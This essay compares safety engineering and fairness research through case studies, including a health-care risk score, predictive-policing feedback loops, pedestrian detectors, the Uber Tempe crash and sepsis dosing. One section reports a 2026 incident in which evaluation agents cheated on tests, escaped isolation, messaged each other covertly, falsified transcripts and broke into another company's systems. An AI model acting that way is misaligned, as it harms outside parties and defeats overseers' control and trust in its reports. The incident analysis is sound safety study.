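The physical definition of safety is one reason. The National Academies committee that adopted it described the wider concerns of the AI safety debate, including fairness, as less well defined. An engineer deciding whether a reactor is safe enough wants losses that people can recognise and count.

Engineers also object that a fairness score describes only a model's outputs. Suppose an audit finds that the hospital's dosing tool recommends too low a dose for 6% of women and 3% of men. An engineer would ask how far the doses fall short, whether the nurse notices, and how soon anyone can correct them. Depending on the answers, the same twofold difference could cause several deaths a year or none.

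Fairness measures can also conflict. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a reader for Stoyanovich and Wood's data-science course, includes a paper by Loftus and colleagues that explains two common measures. *Equalised odds* requires that, among people with the same true outcome, a model is right equally often in each group. *Calibration* requires a prediction to mean the same thing for every group. A model can satisfy both only in special cases, such as when it makes no errors.

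For example, suppose an alarm predicts which patients will get worse overnight. In group A, 200 of 1,000 patients get worse, and in group B, 100 of 1,000. In both groups the alarm catches 80% of these patients and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, so it satisfies equalised odds. But 160 of the 240 alarms in group A are correct (67%), against 80 of 170 in group B (47%), so it fails calibration. Two auditors could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether the alarm is fair if they used different criteria.

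A hazard analysis gives a reason to choose between the measures. If the hazard is a patient who gets worse unnoticed, the hospital should first compare the share of such patients the alarm misses in each group, which is 20% in both. False alarms also become a safety problem if nurses caring for group B start ignoring the alarm.

### Cost in place of need

The best-known audit of a health-care algorithm shows how a reasonable-looking score can miss the cause of harm. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial tool that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year.

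The researchers obtained the tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The tool calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The tool's developers had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost, and by that standard it was almost unbiased. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with the patients' health and found that, at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients received less care, so they cost $1,801 less a year than White patients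 with the same number of chronic conditions. The tool therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though it predicted their costs accurately.

The researchers estimated the effect on enrolment by simulating the replacement of healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the proportion of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

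The doctors' review did little to correct this bias, so it would have been a poor safeguard for engineers to rely on. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made their share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

Changing what the model predicted helped far more. The researchers trained new models on the same kind of data with different targets:

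| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% of patients | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The manufacturer repeated the audit on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

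This case falls within even a narrow definition of safety. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure and diabetes, and the researchers estimate that differences of that size correspond to 7.6% and 30% differences in mortality. They did not show that the tool caused any deaths, which would require knowing how much the programme would have helped the patients it left out. But it is clear how the tool could lead to a loss. It underestimates a patient's illness, nobody offers her a nurse, and her diabetes goes uncontrolled. In STPA's terms, the hospital fails to give a command when it is needed.

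Researchers studying bias found the tool's fault by asking what the hospital used the score for, and a change to the model removed most of it. Engineers can fairly point out that a bias test against the tool's own target would have found almost nothing, but the case still makes it hard to claim that bias research has no bearing on whether a system is safe.

### How patrols shape the crime data

Predictive policing software uses past records to estimate where crime will occur, to help police departments decide where to send officers. It learns where officers and residents have recorded crime, which may not be where most crime happens. Dobbe points out that biased policing can undo a correction to the model if the department later retrains it on what its officers record.

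Imagine two districts with equal crime, and a model that developers have corrected so that each district receives half the patrols. Officers in district A record twice as many offences per patrol, because they stop people for things that officers in district B ignore. The department retrains the model every month on the latest records and divides its patrols accordingly:

1. In the first month, patrols are equal, and officers record two offences in A for every one in B.
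2. The retrained model places two-thirds of crime in A, so the department sends 67% of its patrols there.
3. District A now has twice as many patrols, each recording twice as many offences, so it produces four records for every one in B.
4. The next model sends 80% of patrols to A, and the one after that sends 89%.

A fairness test of the corrected model in the first month would find nothing wrong.

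The loop can start even when officers are unbiased. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled a department that sends one officer each day to one of two districts, choosing in proportion to past records. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds it to the records. The chance that the next record comes from district B is:

*n*<sub>B</sub>*λ*<sub>B</sub> ÷ (*n*<sub>A</sub>*λ*<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>*λ*<sub>B</sub>)

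Here *n* is the number of records from a district and *λ* is the chance that an officer sent there finds a crime. Suppose the chance is 10% in district A and 11% in district B. If the districts start with equal records, the next record has a 52.4% chance of coming from B, which matches B's share of crime. But once B has 60% of the records, that chance is 62.3%, so B's share of the records tends to keep growing. Ensign and colleagues prove that the department eventually sends every patrol to B.

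Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the records no matter where the officer is. If reports and officers' discoveries count equally, and both reflect the true crime rates, the same model gives B 53.6% of patrols in the long run, close to the right figure. Uneven reporting can bias the predictions, though. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation based on Bogotá in which Akpinar and colleagues found that models predicted too few hotspots in districts where residents reported less crime.

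Ensign and colleagues propose discarding more of the offences that officers discover in places they visit often. If officers go to one district 90% of the time and the other 10%, the department drops 90% of the offences they discover in the first and 10% in the second, without having to alter the model. In simulations using data from Oakland, California, this kept patrols near the shares that estimated drug crime would justify. But the remedy corrects only for how often officers visit a district, not for what they choose to record there. In the example with biased officers, it would stop the runaway feedback but still send 67% of patrols to district A instead of half.

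The feedback loop does not always favour the same group. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore under eight settings, comparing the predictive model PredPol with two versions of *hot spots policing*, the older practice of sending officers where recent crime was densest. All three developed feedback loops. PredPol had the smallest average racial gap in police presence in five of the eight settings, and in some cases the loops sent more police to White neighbourhoods. Which method amplified bias fastest depends on the measure. Semsar and colleagues say that PredPol amplified it faster than hot spots policing, but the gap in average police presence changed fastest under short-term hot spots policing in five of the eight settings.

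This evidence comes from mathematics and simulation and rests on assumptions such as a 50% chance that each officer in a neighbourhood detects a given crime. A field trial that Semsar and colleagues review found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the hotspots and days when human analysts did. The trial did not follow the feedback loop over time, and if the analysts' choices were also biased, the comparison would not show it.

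The engineers are right that a score for the policing model alone would miss the feedback loop between patrols, records and retraining. Researchers studying fairness analysed that loop by modelling all three together. *FairSense* (2025) applies a similar approach to several systems that contain learned models, measuring how far unfairness grows as each system runs. Engineers who know only of fairness scores may not have come across this research on bias in whole systems.

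### Children in front of cars

In pedestrian detection, differences in accuracy between groups can lead directly to physical harm. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four data sets. They labelled 20,115 people by age and 16,070 by gender, and used 3,513 existing labels for skin tone.

On average, the proportion of children that the detectors missed was 20.14% higher than the proportion of adults. The gap was 1.19% between men and women and 0.44% between people with light and dark skin. At night, however, the detectors missed significantly more women than men.

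The age gap is worrying because Li and colleagues included only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely hidden, if at all. Partly hidden children would be even harder to detect. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) analyses the fairness of pedestrian detectors by pose and by how much of the person is hidden.

The evidence for the small skin-tone gap is weaker because it comes from a single US data set. The three European ones contained too few people with dark skin. The finding is reassuring about those eight detectors on those images, but a carmaker would still need to test its own.

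These figures are error rates per image, not collision rates. How much a miss matters also depends on what the detector controls. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026) describes a crossing that detects vulnerable pedestrians and gives them more time before the lights change. A miss leaves a pedestrian with too little time to cross, but drivers may still see them and wait. The project evaluates the complete crossing in 10,000 simulations that include realistic detection failures, which is closer to what a safety engineer needs than a detector's score.

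Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, pose a similar hazard because they can read too high on dark skin. Suppose nurses give oxygen when the reading falls below 92%. A patient whose true level is 90% but whose reading is 93% would get no oxygen. A manufacturer that reported only the average error across all patients could easily overlook this problem, particularly if few of them had dark skin.

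### An average that hides a dangerous rate

Exposure can turn a moderate difference in miss rates into a large difference in risk. In an invented example, a detector misses 2% of adults and 12% of children. Children make up 5% of the people in the test images, so the average miss rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 12% = 2.5%, which the carmaker considers acceptable.

In one town, self-driving cars encounter each adult 100 times a year and each child 400 times, because children walk to school along a busy road. The rest of the car's safety system works so well that only one miss in ten million ends in a collision. A person's yearly risk is:

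risk = encounters per year × miss rate × P(collision after a miss)

| | Encounters per year | Miss rate | Yearly risk of being hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 100 | 2% | 0.2 in a million |
| Child | 400 | 12% | 4.8 in a million |
| Average resident, if 5% are children | 115 | | 0.43 in a million |

If the town's risk limit is one in a million per person, the average resident is well within it, but a child's risk is almost five times the limit. The detector misses children six times as often as adults, and a child's risk is 24 times an adult's.

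The carmaker could bring the risk to children within the limit by reducing the detector's miss rate for them to 2.5%. It could instead leave the detector alone and have the cars drive slowly enough near schools that a miss is five times less likely to end in a collision. An engineer might well prefer to slow the cars, but she would not know she needed to unless somebody had measured the miss rate for children.

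Equal miss rates would not necessarily make the town safe. If an update made the detector miss 12% of adults as well, the gap would disappear, but more people would be hit. Adults in this town could have a miss rate of 10% before reaching the limit, because they meet fewer cars. For this hazard, the engineer needs each group's miss rate, and the gap between them is of little use to her.

### Connecting a measurement to a hazard

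A bias measurement becomes safety evidence when somebody ties it to a hazard, an exposed group and a use. For example, a test might show that, on roads near a particular school, a detector misses 12% of children at the distance where the car must begin to brake. An engineer can turn that result directly into a derived safety requirement, whereas a general finding that the detector is biased against children doesn't specify the hazard or the use.

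The same approach would have changed what people measured in the other cases:

| System | Measurement that misses the problem | Measurement tied to the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Extra-care programme | Later costs of Black and White patients with the same score | Untreated illness among patients just below the enrolment threshold, by race |
| Predictive policing | Patrols the model recommends before use | Change in each district's patrols after repeated retraining, compared with an independent estimate of crime |
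| Self-driving car | Average miss rate across test images | Miss rate for children at braking distance, where and when they cross |

Model researchers and safety engineers would each struggle to produce the right-hand column alone. Safety engineers can use a hazard analysis to identify children near schools as an exposed group, but somebody still has to label thousands of images by age to find out how often the detector misses them. Li and colleagues could measure the age gap without knowing how any particular car brakes.

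The condition also excludes some bias research. If a phone's photo album recognises some people's faces less reliably than others', that may be insulting, and the developer should fix it, but there is no obvious way it could injure anyone. A safety engineer who uses the physical definition of safety can consistently ignore that result, but not the result for children.

### Losses that leave no injury

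Many fairness researchers would reject the physical definition. Kroll and colleagues, who start from system safety, say the harms of automated systems include intrusive surveillance, damage to people's dignity, and the loss of jobs, basic freedoms and social services. On this view, a man whom police stop every week because of the policing loop has suffered a loss even if nobody injures him.

Financial harm can also lead to physical harm later. Dobbe describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The country's data protection agency concluded that officials had used a risk classification system in the process. Many families fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars, and some people killed themselves. An analyst who had excluded financial harm at the start would have had no reason to examine the system,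 although it contributed to a chain of events that ended in deaths. Dobbe thinks a hazard analysis that considered how a false accusation affects a family would have led to safeguards, including a proper way to contest accusations.

Engineers can reasonably reply that people usually agree on whether someone has died, but may disagree on whether a patrol is an intrusion or a protection, and on how much patrolling is too much. A safety team that accepts every social harm as a loss may end up with losses it cannot measure and disputes it has no authority to settle. Some of these disputes are about whether to use a model at all. Kusner and Loftus, in an article that Stoyanovich and Wood also reprint, argue that a more accurate model would not resolve many of the ethical objections to predictive policing.

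The difficulty of agreeing on what counts as a loss is a reason to bring in the people affected. Some social harms are also easy to identify. A wrongful accusation of fraud is about as definite an event as a wrong dose, and STPA can start from either. Keeping the physical definition may make sense for a team that certifies aircraft, but it makes less sense as a rule for the whole profession. Dobbe observes that Dutch public administration was advanced in its use of digital systems but had little experience in dealing with safety hazards. Its officials therefore probably needed the engineers' help more than an aircraft maker would.

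## What accident and incident investigations found

Accident investigators work back from harm to its causes, so their reports can be used to check the engineers' claim directly. A reader can list the causes of a loss and ask which ones a researcher who studied only the model could have found. The answer is quite different for a car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 and for a group of AI agents that broke into another company's computers in 2026.

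### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame. Its investigators reconstructed the crash from the car's own data in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

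| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified the woman | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
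| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time its classification of her changed, it discarded the record of her past positions and treated her as a new object with no direction of travel. It therefore kept predicting that she would stand still or move along with the traffic, although she was walking steadily across the road. Uber's designers had also not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The system could predict such a crossing only if it classified the person as a pedestrian continuously and measured their speed.

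The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to withhold hard braking for the first second, because a false alarm might otherwise make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car didn't signal to her that it had begun. Avoiding the woman already required harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use, and the designers had not provided for hard braking just to soften an impact. When the second was up, the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, but it hit the woman at 39 mph.

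A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows how much these design choices mattered. When the one-second delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and moving at 19.3 metres per second. If a car brakes with constant deceleration *a* over a distance *d*, its speed *v* at the end follows from its starting speed *v₀*:

*v*² = *v₀*² − 2*ad*

Braking immediately at the system's maximum deceleration of 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. With that limit, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph even with no delay. Uber later removed the delay and raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. In the same calculation, these changes give an impact speed of about 23 mph, but they don't make the software better at recognising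 a pedestrian.

The car also had Volvo's factory-installed emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with the factory system on. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the scene with a dummy on a closed course, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

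The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and last looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Uber put two people in each car until about five months before the crash, when it went down to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The few they watched between April 2017 and February 2018 showed 18 operators breaking the company's phone rules. Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees, but no safety division and nobody whose only job was to manage the safety of road tests.

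### Where the causes lay

The causes that the NTSB described can be sorted by where they lay:

| Where | Causes |
|---|---|
| Model | The software never recognised the woman as a pedestrian |
| Surrounding software | It discarded her earlier positions with each new classification; it did not expect people to cross away from crosswalks; it delayed and limited emergency braking; Uber had switched off the factory brake |
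| People | The operator watched her phone; the woman, possibly impaired by drugs, crossed in front of an approaching car |
| Organisation | Uber removed the second operator, rarely checked on the remaining one and had weak procedures for assessing risk; Arizona supervised such tests too little |

The border between the first two rows is approximate, because the software that predicted people's paths may also have contained learned parts.

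A researcher who studied only the model could have found the first cause, given enough test images of people pushing bicycles across roads at night, but she could easily have underestimated it. A classifier that switches between "vehicle" and "bicycle" has still detected an object, and either label might have been good enough to predict a collision if the rest of the software had kept the object's earlier positions. The switching became dangerous because another part of the software discarded those positions whenever the label changed. The system reported no faults during the trip, and the accident was of the kind Leveson describes, in which no component fails.

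People at Uber knew that jaywalking was a hazard. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber trained them on a closed course with motorised pedestrian dummies. But nobody had turned this knowledge into a software requirement. Uber's incident records would not have helped much either, because a company that learned only from them would have focused on rear-end collisions. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents they listed with cars in autonomous mode, 33 involved another vehicle hitting the test car.

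Kroll and colleagues describe a similar failure in aviation. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX-8 was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. But the 737 MAX-8 version differed in important ways. Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences, and fatal accidents followed.

Most of the causes in Tempe therefore lay outside the model, but that count does not show how much each cause mattered. Uber reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. The new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time to avoid her without an operator's help. Uber had improved both recognition and path prediction, so the result cannot be credited to the model alone, and the company was testing its own product. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that work on the model was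 irrelevant to this death. An attentive operator or a working factory brake would probably have saved her too.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing to it. Many safety engineers dislike ranking causes this way. Kroll and colleagues argue that accidents come from a combination of factors, and that investigators should generally assume the people involved acted in good faith. That assumption is hard to apply to an operator who was watching television at the wheel. But the NTSB also called her long distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. Research suggests that the fewer mistakes an automated system makes, the worse its supervisors become at catching them. A better model could therefore have weakened the safeguard Uber relied on, unless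 the company also changed how it supervised its operators.

### Agents that attacked another company

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into computers. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which a model has to exploit a known weakness in software. The models ran as agents that could use software tools and act over many steps, in test environments that OpenAI had isolated from the internet. Some agents escaped and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI connected the attack with its agents on 20 July and disclosed it the next day.

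There are two detailed accounts, OpenAI's own technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August. Two employees of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote the second with an employee of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700, at most a few per cent of all the agents, went on to take part in the attack.

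The two accounts differ on what the agents wanted. OpenAI says they were cheating by looking for solutions to the exercises. According to METR, the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the codes that counted as correct answers. They mainly wanted to know how the automated scorer worked, because they assumed in their written reasoning that it would reject a code obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. If so, the agents had what Leveson would call a wrong process model, and hundreds of them attacked a company to get around a check that did not exist.

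METR's account is more detailed and rests on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers to a test more carefully would do little to stop agents that already have them. Both accounts agree that the agents were trying to pass a test, not to damage Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, likewise said in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

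### The model's conduct and the faulty test

OpenAI blames a rare combination of three factors: exercises that nobody could solve, a model trained to keep trying for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew models away from their assigned tasks.

OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the incident. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. It found a way to reach the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded it for a correct answer. During one of the runs, agents also tried more often to probe off-limits parts of their environment. METR found that during the attack, some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

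The evidence about the test is just as strong. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and at least some of these were impossible by mistake. They made up 22% of the set but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the broken ones. It does suggest that few of these agents would have looked for a way to cheat if they had been able to do what OpenAI asked.

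OpenAI had also removed the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure what the models could do without them. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it restored the instructions and software that surround its models in ordinary use, and the models' tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. A model's behavior thus depends partly on its context, as Dobbe argued. But instructions only help if a model follows them, and getting models to do so is a large part of alignment research.

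OpenAI had several chances to intervene. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, on-call staff traced a security tool's alarm to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. They shut it down, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says more mildly that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

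| Where | Causes |
|---|---|
| Model | A tendency to cheat and to probe off-limits systems, which training had rewarded; great persistence; willingness to join an attack that agents recognised as outside their task |
| Surrounding software | Impossible exercises; weaknesses in the isolation; a shared service through which agents could communicate; no product safeguards |
| People | Staff on call let the test continue in June |
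| Organisation | Little monitoring of agents' reasoning during research; no clear procedure for escalating this kind of behaviour |

A researcher who studied the model could have found much of what is in the first row, because the rising rate of cheating was visible in the training records once OpenAI looked for it. She would have had more trouble predicting the attack from tests of one agent at a time. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked their own scores on experiments to gather information for the others.

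Anthropic also disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A correct configuration might well have prevented the breaches, but the fault was not only in the test, because the models still had to break into the computers that the wrong setting let them reach.

### An error and a search

Uber's car did nothing to defeat its safeguards. If its factory braking system had been on, it would have worked equally well however the software classified the pedestrian. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, searched for gaps in the barriers around them, and a barrier that stops accidental errors may not stop an agent that is looking for a way through.

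Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt to get past a barrier has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. One agent that makes ten attempts succeeds about 0.1% of the time. If 1,200 agents make ten independent attempts each, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^12,000 ≈ 70%

These agents shared what they learned, so one agent's success could help all of them. A safety engineer who didn't know that the agents would search and cooperate would have misjudged the barrier's strength by a factor of several hundred.

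The engineer could reply, largely correctly for this incident, that OpenAI needed better isolation rather than a better understanding of its models. Agents with no route out would have kept cheating inside the test environment but harmed nobody outside it. Bloomfield and Rushby's drone, which conventional equipment keeps inside its airspace, is safe for the same reason. But how strong the isolation must be depends on what the models can do and what they tend to try. In Tempe, engineers could have removed most of the danger knowing only that the model sometimes makes mistakes. The 2026 incident required both the model's conduct and the faulty environment, and an engineer would have needed to know about the conduct to fix the environment.

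### How far investigations can be trusted

The contrast between the two cases may come partly from who investigated them. The NTSB specialises in transport accidents, spent twenty months on the crash and looked closely at how Uber managed safety. The METR and Redwood investigators study AI behaviour and spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI decided which dates and questions they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They examined the model's conduct, but the company's own investigation and most of the earlier warning signs were outside their scope, so the account of OpenAI's oversight comes mainly from OpenAI. An agency with the NTSB's powers might have found more causes in the organisation.

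The physical evidence was also simpler in Tempe, where nothing suggested that the car had altered its own records. By contrast, METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Even a perfect investigation covers only a case that ended badly. If operators are distracted on nine out of ten trips that end safely, distraction explains very little about crashes, even if ten crash reports all mention it. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and judging how dangerous the wavering classifications were would require knowing how often they occurred on those trips without consequences.

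Selecting cases by outcome particularly understates the value of research that prevents harm. If a developer finds a fault in a model and fixes it before release, there is no accident and nobody writes a report. A collection of accident reports could therefore make both model research and hazard analysis look useless even if they were very effective.

Hindsight makes causes look more obvious than they were. Kroll and colleagues argue that the hazards behind famous disasters were usually well known beforehand and that organisations failed to act on them. That fits the jaywalkers in Tempe and the June alarm at OpenAI. But investigators know which warning came before the disaster, while the staff on call had to pick it out from any others they were handling. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, it expanded that monitoring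 after learning what the agents had done, and a fair test would also count false alarms on ordinary days.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically. It also wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Investigators with that access could change one condition at a time, for example by giving the same model only solvable exercises, and see whether it still tried to escape.

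## Trials of safety-engineering methods on AI systems

Engineers use hazard analysis to find possible causes of accidents before they happen, but few researchers have published trials of it on AI. The trial that got furthest began with a concern about how a drug can hurt people and led to a change inside a learned model. Other researchers have applied STPA, a hazard analysis method, to whole AI products and found many more possible hazards, but their work ended before anyone had fixed one.

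### An "AI sandwich"

McDermid and Jia, who complained in 2020 that the two communities lacked a shared terminology, also proposed a way for them to work together. It has three layers, with machine learning in the middle and established engineering above and below it:

- *System safety.* Safety engineers and people who know the field, such as doctors, identify hazards and turn them into derived safety requirements. They also assemble the safety case.
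- *Machine-learning safety.* Specialists collect the data, train the model and check it against those requirements. Problems from AI safety research, such as reward hacking and distributional shift, belong here.
- *Safety-critical software engineering.* Programmers avoid the most error-prone features of their programming language and run tools that look for mistakes in the code.

The top layer supplies requirements, and the two lower layers supply evidence that the system meets them. If the model doesn't meet the requirements, engineers and machine-learning specialists revise the requirements and the model together. The bottom layer is needed because a learned model still runs on ordinary code, where an error as simple as a division by zero can have unpredictable effects.

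### Sudden changes in a drug dose

McDermid and Jia illustrated the layers with a model for treating sepsis, closely similar to the hospital's dosing tool. When fluids alone cannot keep a patient's blood pressure up, doctors add a vasopressor, a drug that raises it. *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports that hospital mortality at that stage is above 40% and that the right balance of fluids and vasopressors is still disputed. Researchers have therefore tried to use hospital records to learn a better treatment policy, a rule for choosing each dose.

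McDermid and Jia rebuilt one such model, which Raghu and colleagues had published in 2017. At each step of treatment, the model uses the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and treatment so far to recommend one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor. The patient records came from MIMIC-III, a database that Nagendran and colleagues describe as covering more than 60,000 intensive-care admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012.

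The hazard was a sudden change in the vasopressor dose. A rapid increase can cause dangerously high blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm, and a rapid decrease can make blood pressure collapse. McDermid and Jia counted a change as sudden if it exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute between one step and the next. Such a change occurred in 2.6% of patients under the clinicians' actual treatment and in 35% under the learned policy.

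The way Raghu and colleagues trained their model may help explain the difference. According to the review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, the model received a reward only at the end of treatment, and the reward was positive if the patient survived. This reward did not favour a steady course of treatment over an erratic one. Clinicians also rarely made such large changes, so the records contained few examples of what happened after them.

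McDermid and Jia drew a *bow-tie diagram*, which places a hazard in the middle with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. They traced possible causes to each of the three layers: the engineers might have missed a safety constraint, the developers might have trained the model without enough care, or the code might contain a defect. The main safety requirement they derived was to bring the number of changes above 0.75 closer to the clinicians' level.

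Meeting it required knowledge of how the model learned. The model chose each dose from its description of the patient's current state, and that description left out how far the dose had moved since the previous step. McDermid and Jia added this as a new variable. They also added a penalty to the cost function, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. In simplified form:

cost = original cost + *λ* × penalty for dose changes above 0.75

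Here *λ* sets the weight of the penalty relative to the original aim. The two changes depend on each other. Without the new variable, the model would have had trouble identifying which recommendations would incur the penalty. The variable alone would have given the model no particular incentive to avoid large changes.

| Policy | Patients with a sudden major change | Per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
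| Clinicians | 2.6% | 26 |
| Original model | 35% | 350 |
| Modified model | 7.87% | 79 |

The changes cut the model's rate by 77.5%. For the software layer, McDermid and Jia ran Pylint, a tool that sorts the problems it finds in a program into likely bugs, warnings and style issues. They wanted no likely bugs left but would accept some style issues. A clean result makes the other test results easier to trust, though it doesn't show whether a dose is safe.

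The sepsis study illustrates what each side can contribute. An average performance score gave no reason to look for sudden changes in dose, so someone had to know that such changes were dangerous and count them. But knowing the danger did not explain why the model behaved that way, and the remedy was to change the model.

### How much safer the policy became

The modified policy still made sudden changes for three times as many patients as the clinicians did. It met the requirement, which was only that its rate be "closer to" theirs. A hospital would need to choose a specific rate it was prepared to accept and justify that choice.

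The clinicians' own rate may also be the wrong target. A patient whose blood pressure is collapsing might need a large increase at once, so some of the changes in the 2.6% may have been appropriate. McDermid and Jia cite evidence that doctors' current use of these drugs is not optimal.

The threshold of 0.75 is very close to the largest change the model could make, which is from zero at its lowest vasopressor level to 0.786 at its highest. A change of 0.74 would not count as sudden, although it is unlikely to be much safer. A penalty with a sharp threshold can also teach a model to stay just below the threshold, which is a mild form of reward hacking.

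The evidence is retrospective. No patient received the model's doses, so nobody knows how patients would have responded to them. McDermid and Jia also do not report how the penalty affected the policy's expected effect on survival. A model trained to avoid large dose changes might be too slow to help a patient who suddenly gets worse. An engineer would want to check for this second hazard before concluding that the penalty made the model safer overall.

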